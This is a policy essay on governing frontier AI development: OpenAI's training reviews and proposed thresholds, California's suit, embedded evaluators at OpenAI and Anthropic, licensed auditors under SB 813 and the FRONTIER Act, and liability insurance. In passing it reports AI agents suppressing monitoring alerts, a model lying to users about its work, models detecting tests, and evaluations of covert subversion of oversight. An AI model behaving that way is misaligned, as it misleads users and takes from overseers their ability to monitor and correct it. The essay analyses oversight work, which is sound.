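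Comparing a new model with the previous one is easier than judging whether it is "adequately aligned", but the comparison only works if the previous model was good enough. A more capable model can also do more damage with the same tendencies, so matching its predecessor may not be sufficient.

Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, but it makes the decision weaker evidence of how OpenAI handles a conflict between safety and sales. A harder case would be a model that customers liked but that showed faint signs of sabotaging safety research.

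The decision also stopped a release but not further scaling. OpenAI hoped to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model and build later GPT-6 models from it. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came only about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

### Safety cases and the three-stage review

In September, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Altman wrote that older policies such as the Preparedness Framework had focused on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to development. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports him saying that OpenAI already wrote safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expected to improve a model substantially. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run continues but treats a full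 safety case as an "aspirational north star", so the safety cases Altman described were probably less rigorous than the term suggests.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest press account of the procedure. Once the safety case for a run is finished, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes a separate view of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research head or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

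Giving each reviewer a veto makes wrongful approval less likely but wrongful delay more likely. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the research head and chief scientist are also responsible for research progress. The Safety and Security Committee gets access to the documents but is not an approver. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all of them.

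These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet rely on alignment. Once employees start using a model, it may gain access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so safety depends more on how the model behaves. The review before internal use is therefore the first point at which safety depends heavily on a judgement of alignment. In July the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and on paper the new review does so.

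The post is less firm about who conducts that review. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, so the post doesn't guarantee that either body will examine a particular model before it advances.

### Shared thresholds without a named judge

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI can surpass people, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first demonstration would concern monitorability, which is how reliably people can detect unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. The proposal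 builds on an essay of 22 November by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Altman and Brockman don't say who would judge the demonstrations. They accept that interpreting the standards will "require some degree of judgment", and they leave the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence to "society". The post gives no values for the thresholds and no test for what would be sufficient. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that it also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Elsewhere, OpenAI said in September that the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, state laws and a federal framework could all help regulate AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns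 of autonomous AI risks*. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create by early 2027, which thezvi mentions, could also be responsible for the thresholds.

The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely pieces, so a lower number is better. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, assigning it the same overall probability. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and the second into 1,250, a perplexity of 10 for the first corresponds to about 6.3 for the second (10 to the power of 0.8).

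Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity. The company has published its perplexity figures over time, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them. Any judge would need access to the models and a common test before the thresholds could bind anyone.

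### Would OpenAI pause against stronger competition?

Altman and Brockman base their argument for shared standards partly on OpenAI's own experience. They write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its own training. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when, in thezvi's view, Claude Opus 5.5 had left Anthropic in a strong position, so it sometimes holds back even when it isn't comfortably ahead.

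OpenAI's two full pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. Both followed security failures, and continuing would also have hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation and lost trust. Nobody has yet seen OpenAI accept a delay long enough to lose its place among the leading companies. Altman wrote in September that pacing does not mean stopping. He added that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness, which leaves open whether foreign pressure might.

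Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change, but it would decide for itself whether it had met them. It could therefore lower its alignment gate when facing strong competition from a careless developer, which is when such a gate would matter most.

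### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. The suit also names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to provide oversight.

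Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. His office counts at least 80 incidents. If each of the 80 were one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though a court might count violations differently. The order would probably matter more than the fines, because a judge could enforce conditions on testing that OpenAI now sets for itself.

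OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report on the attack, the independent report it commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. Bonta's office, however, says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. His complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI and its competitors may conclude that disclosing less is safer, unless the law requires them to report such failures.

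Courts usually act after the harm, and judges have no special expertise in alignment. But Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has guardrails that a third party has approved.

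## Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories

Third parties already examine models inside OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company lets them approve or reject anything. In embedded evaluation, staff of an outside organisation work at a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's, and publish what they find. The chief executives of both companies promised this in September 2026. By late November, Anthropic had come close to keeping the promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had agreed to narrower work with four.

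### What Amodei and Altman promised

In earlier outside testing, evaluators could examine a model but had little control over what the public learned. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. OpenAI reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

Amodei proposed much more open access in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Anthropic's reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Amodei, quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms he offered. Evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those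 of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could speak directly to employees and publish their conclusions without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Altman called this "a great idea" the same day and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Both pledges concerned what evaluators could see and publish, and the companies kept control over decisions about training and release.

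### The White House Accord

Six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Independent evaluation is one of the Accord's four safety measures. President Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but CNBC (2026) notes that it is voluntary.

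The Accord is also much vaguer than the pledges. According to Reuters, it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could presumably comply by choosing a friendly firm and giving it a narrow task.

### Faculty and the problem of commercial ties

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) says Faculty will lead work on alignment assessments, adversarial testing of models and tests of their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report.

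Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The letter appears to be the one from September that Reuters describes, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories also want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

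Accenture fails the letter's test. Losing Anthropic's fees might not hurt a company of its size much, but a critical report could still put the wider partnership at risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the funding question is unsettled and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a policy nonprofit, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on laboratories for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" their work.

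### Who controls publication

As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The parties also discussed having laboratory staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

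Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

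OpenAI had been stricter than that only two months earlier. In the pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they found vulnerabilities that OpenAI later patched. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

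Some of this conflict is hard to avoid, because the details that matter most for judging risk may also be useful to a competitor. A company can have an honest reason for a redaction that happens to protect its reputation. A right to dispute redactions in public is therefore quite valuable, even if the evaluator can't reveal what is missing.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR gained employee-level access to Anthropic on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction.

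The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. Withholding it could matter if, for example, a new design made a model's reasoning harder for people to read. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. Other METR researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

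Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

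### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
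|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
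| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to testing whether a model is aligned well enough. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. For example, if monitors could not detect that reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak support for the claim that models made no attempts, because any attempts would have gone unnoticed.

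Apollo will see selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training, along with training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring systems. It will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

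OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule about staff conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests that it is true, or if Apollo can confirm it another way, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest and withholds the logs as a security risk, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not that the monitor was switched off.

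A rule like this is defensible, since an engineer may be mistaken and a formal attestation puts the company on record. But it leaves OpenAI in control of the evidence that employee-like access was supposed to provide.

The other engagements are narrower still. Transluce has only six weeks, although it and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would examine how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

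thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step that nobody forced on OpenAI, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he extends the complaint to the industry, saying that laboratories have found full access too awkward because they have intellectual property to hide.

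### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Within weeks of Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to embedding assessors.

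Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee may break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator. It isn't clear from the public evidence whether these three broke one. Either way, the dismissals probably made the evaluators' work harder, because they learn much less from interviewing employees who don't know what they can safely say. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

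Balesni also said he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access in his last week. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. After OpenAI announced the November agreements, all three researchers said the company was retreating from that promise.

### A small field

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so its six people at Anthropic are more than a tenth of the organisation. Placing six at each of the Accord's signatories would require 36. METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has grown this year from eight employees to about 30 and raised $40 million, according to CNBC. Accenture,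 a consulting firm with commercial ties to Anthropic, plans an investment that would average at least $200 million a year, so it may soon outspend the nonprofits.

The shortage of people already affects the quality of the work. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack originally had two days at OpenAI and ended up with six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

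### What an evaluator can change without a veto

No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can block further scaling; evaluators can only influence the people who decide. At Anthropic, those people are still Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, while at OpenAI the company's own leaders hold the vetoes over a training run.

The main advantage of embedding is that this influence can start earlier. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to raise a problem before training or internal use, rather than shortly before public release. Raising it will often be enough, because companies want to fix many of the faults that evaluators find, as OpenAI did after the monitoring pilot. A veto matters when the company disagrees with the finding or doesn't want to pay for the remedy.

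In that case, the evaluator needs help from someone with more power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's Trust can appoint a majority of the directors, but both bodies depend heavily on what management tells them. An independent report gives them a second account and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. Publicity can add pressure from customers, investors and staff.

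Regulators and courts could do more. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order changes, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR has neither advantage. Its findings could still help officials such as Bonta, whose office was dissatisfied with OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas.

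The more a report can harm a company, the more reason the company has to keep evaluators out or narrow their work. METR and Redwood accepted OpenAI's edits to the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the attack, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. Even an unpaid evaluator may therefore soften a report to protect its own or others' access.

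Evaluators may also finish too late. OpenAI has recently made about one release every two months, and at that pace it could release two more versions of Astra during Apollo's four months. A narrow assessment can also make a model look more thoroughly checked than it is. METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly excluded its alignment, but a reader who hears that METR evaluated the model could easily miss that exclusion.

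In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of frontier AI legislation. Depending on its wording, such a law could stop a company from choosing its evaluators or dismissing them over inconvenient findings. Someone with legal authority would still have to act on what the evaluators found.

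## Licensed private auditors in American law

A government licence could give private evaluators some of the legal standing that METR and Apollo lack. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire a federally licensed auditor. Private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers against set standards are called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither the federal bill nor California's IVO law lets an IVO stop a training run, and both let the developer choose its IVO.

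### Regulatory markets

IVOs are based on the idea of a regulatory market, which *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) presents as a middle way between state regulation and self-regulation. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded and works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have more of it, but they aren't accountable to voters for decisions about values, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit.

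Suppose a government wants to limit fraud in banks that use AI. It first sets the required outcome, perhaps a maximum rate at which a bank's AI may approve fraudulent transactions. Private firms then apply for licences by showing that their methods can keep banks within that limit. Every bank must buy oversight from one of the licensed firms, which writes the detailed rules, monitors the bank and penalises violations. The government audits the firms and withdraws the licence of any firm whose banks approve too much fraud.

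Hadfield and Clark expect competition between the licensed firms to produce better methods, such as software that constantly samples a bank's transactions. Competition could also make the firms more lenient, since banks may prefer an undemanding regulator. The threat of losing their licences is supposed to prevent this, so the scheme depends on the government noticing which firms are too lenient.

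The government can judge auditors by their records much more easily for fraud than for catastrophes. Suppose a strict auditor and a lax one each oversee three AI developers for five years, and each developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is 1% under the strict auditor and 3% under the lax one. The strict auditor then has an 86% chance of a clean record after five years (0.99 to the power of 15), and the lax one still has a 63% chance. The government would learn very little from these records, and anything it did learn would come after a catastrophe had already happened.

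A government could judge auditors by something it can measure more often. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer. Anyone with the right set of questions can check this. But since models can detect tests, an auditor could meet a numerical target for alignment without making models any safer. Hadfield and Clark don't claim that regulatory markets will work in all circumstances.

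### California's two laws

California's SB 813 started out much stronger than the version that passed. The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a model if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026, the bill called for a state commission on AI standards. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the policy nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source.

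The governor signed a version without the immunity or the commission on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. A company can pay its own IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

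No company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), so a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to order one. A bad report also doesn't stop a developer from proceeding. The main incentive to hire an IVO is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system must treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. IVOs must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found.

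AB 1405, which became law on the same day, deals with registering AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that an early version would have had auditors enroll with the same agency and follow minimum standards whenever another state law required an audit. A later version let the public report misconduct by auditors, and the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the program, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Rules like these can make auditors more trustworthy, but they don't give developers a new reason to hire one.

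### The FRONTIER Act

The strongest proposal is a federal bill, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees. An earlier draft had the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

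The bill would require two kinds of review. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a review by an IVO. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, stresses that the two reviews differ. Suppose a developer's policy requires a sabotage test before staff may use a new model. The compliance auditor checks that the developer ran the test, and the IVO judges whether passing it is good enough evidence of safety.

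| | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the auditor | California's Government Operations Agency | Nobody, though the auditor must show competence | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who chooses it | The company, if it wants one | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence |
| Who pays | The company may, whatever the result | The developer may, whatever the result | Presumably the developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to come |
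| What it judges | Risks of an AI system | Whether the developer follows its own policy | Whether the developer's policy and safeguards are adequate |
| Does a bad finding stop anything? | No | Not by itself, but the Attorney General can sue | Not by itself, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend work if the risk is imminent |

The IVO's standard leaves a great deal of discretion. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If an IVO values a model's benefits at $200 billion and the harm from a catastrophe at $5 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 4%. An IVO would accept the model if it estimated that chance at 3% and reject it at 5%, although no existing test of alignment can distinguish between the two. A model with twice the benefits could pass with almost twice the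 risk.

Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make trade-offs of this kind. The Under Secretary would have some control, because each licence applicant must submit its proposed metrics and methods for approval. But the bill does not set a value for the benefits or the harm.

An IVO would assess alignment only where it affects the risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers models that escape their developer's control, and IVOs must look at internal use as well as public release. But a model that often lies to users about its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, might pass easily.

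### What happens after a bad finding

An IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it found that a developer's monitoring was too weak for a model helping to train its successor, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Training could continue throughout. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but no specific penalty for rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations might add one.

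If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, who can also act without a referral, may suspend a model's training, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

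The bill creates a strong power to stop scaling, but only in emergencies. It defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". A model that quietly weakens safety research might cause harm several generations later, and it isn't clear that the Secretary could suspend its use on that basis. If the IVO considers the safeguards inadequate but the danger not yet imminent, the developer still decides whether to continue.

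The threat of losing its licence gives the IVO a good reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This could lead IVOs to warn too much to protect themselves, although warnings that do not stop a developer from proceeding cause little wrongful delay. The threat matters more because victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO, since they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

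The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules, and developers have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one gets its licence. The first report could follow six months later, so the process would take roughly two years even if licensing took no time.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that this was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The bill may appeal to developers partly because it would block states from imposing new duties on them in this area. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois' SB 315, which also relies on private assessors, among the state laws the bill targets. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers.

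Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would bring the auditor's role closer to an approval check before training, but auditing that process is still weaker than having the power to stop it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so the rewritten bill has a better chance in the new Congress, though it would normally still need the president's signature.

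### A single body instead of competing auditors

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities brokers. The Authority is a private nonprofit that writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its members pay for it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules.

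Copying this arrangement would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. If the law required membership, the power to expel a member could also work like a veto. But the brokers' body has thousands of members, so no single firm pays for much of its budget. A similar body for frontier AI might depend on five or six companies that would all want the same thing from it, so the risk of capture would be high without strong supervision from a public agency.

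### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, objects to independent verification organisations (IVOs) mainly because developers would choose and pay them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that an IVO's financial interest may conflict with high safety standards. The same criticism applies to a pilot scheme in Connecticut, where a state department may approve up to five IVOs whose certificates would help companies in court.

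Banning payment by result only partly solves this. The ban protects the auditor's fee for the current report, but the auditor also wants next year's contract. If five developers need an IVO and three IVOs have licences, the average IVO has fewer than two clients, so losing one could cost it half its income or more.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator on 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For two years, about half of the plants, picked at random, instead had auditors who were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, a practice known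 as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal rules, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was about 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show precisely how much each contributed.

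Some of this carries over to AI easily. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would already collect registration fees from developers, and Congress could add a levy to pay for IVOs and let the Under Secretary assign them. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is a kind of back-check. It doesn't require a different IVO to do the extra assessment, and adding that requirement would be an easy improvement. Random assignment is harder because there are only a few qualified evaluators, and each newly assigned one would have to learn a developer's systems from scratch.

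The larger difference is that Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution and had a reason to lie about it, whereas an honest AI evaluator may still get the wrong answer. Back-checking catches an auditor who misreports a result, but if a model detects the test and changes its behaviour, a second evaluator will be fooled too. Central payment and assignment would therefore make evaluators more independent but do little to improve their expertise.

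### Insurance as an alternative

LawAI's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger, so it has a reason to examine a model carefully. It would charge more for a riskier model, and the developer could lower the premium by improving its safeguards. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a report commissioned by the state, argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies, which often know best how to reduce that risk cheaply.

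Insurers may also pay for safety measures that no single customer would buy. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, and a company that insures the whole street benefits from that protection even though the house's owner does not. Similarly, an insurer that covers several AI developers might fund research that makes all their models safer.

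Insurance usually prices risk without forbidding it, so a developer that can afford the premium can go ahead. But if the law prohibited training without insurance, a training run could not go ahead if every insurer refused to cover it, and the insurers would together act as the certifier. They would decide based on whether the policy was profitable for them, which may be quite different from whether the model was aligned well enough.

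An insurer's interests differ most from society's when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of insurance, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the insurer's is only $100 million because its payout is capped. A safeguard that halves the risk and costs $1 billion a year would save society $5 billion a year. It would save the insurer only $50 million, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it.

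Insurers also have almost no past losses from which to estimate that 1%. Some respond by excluding AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. AI losses may also arrive together. Car crashes are mostly independent, so an insurer can pay for this year's crashes out of everyone's premiums, but a flaw in one widely used model could harm a million customers on the same day.

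CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a government backstop for the largest losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that law, nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds their coverage, up to a cap on their liability. A backstop would make AI easier to insure, but it would give insurers even less reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

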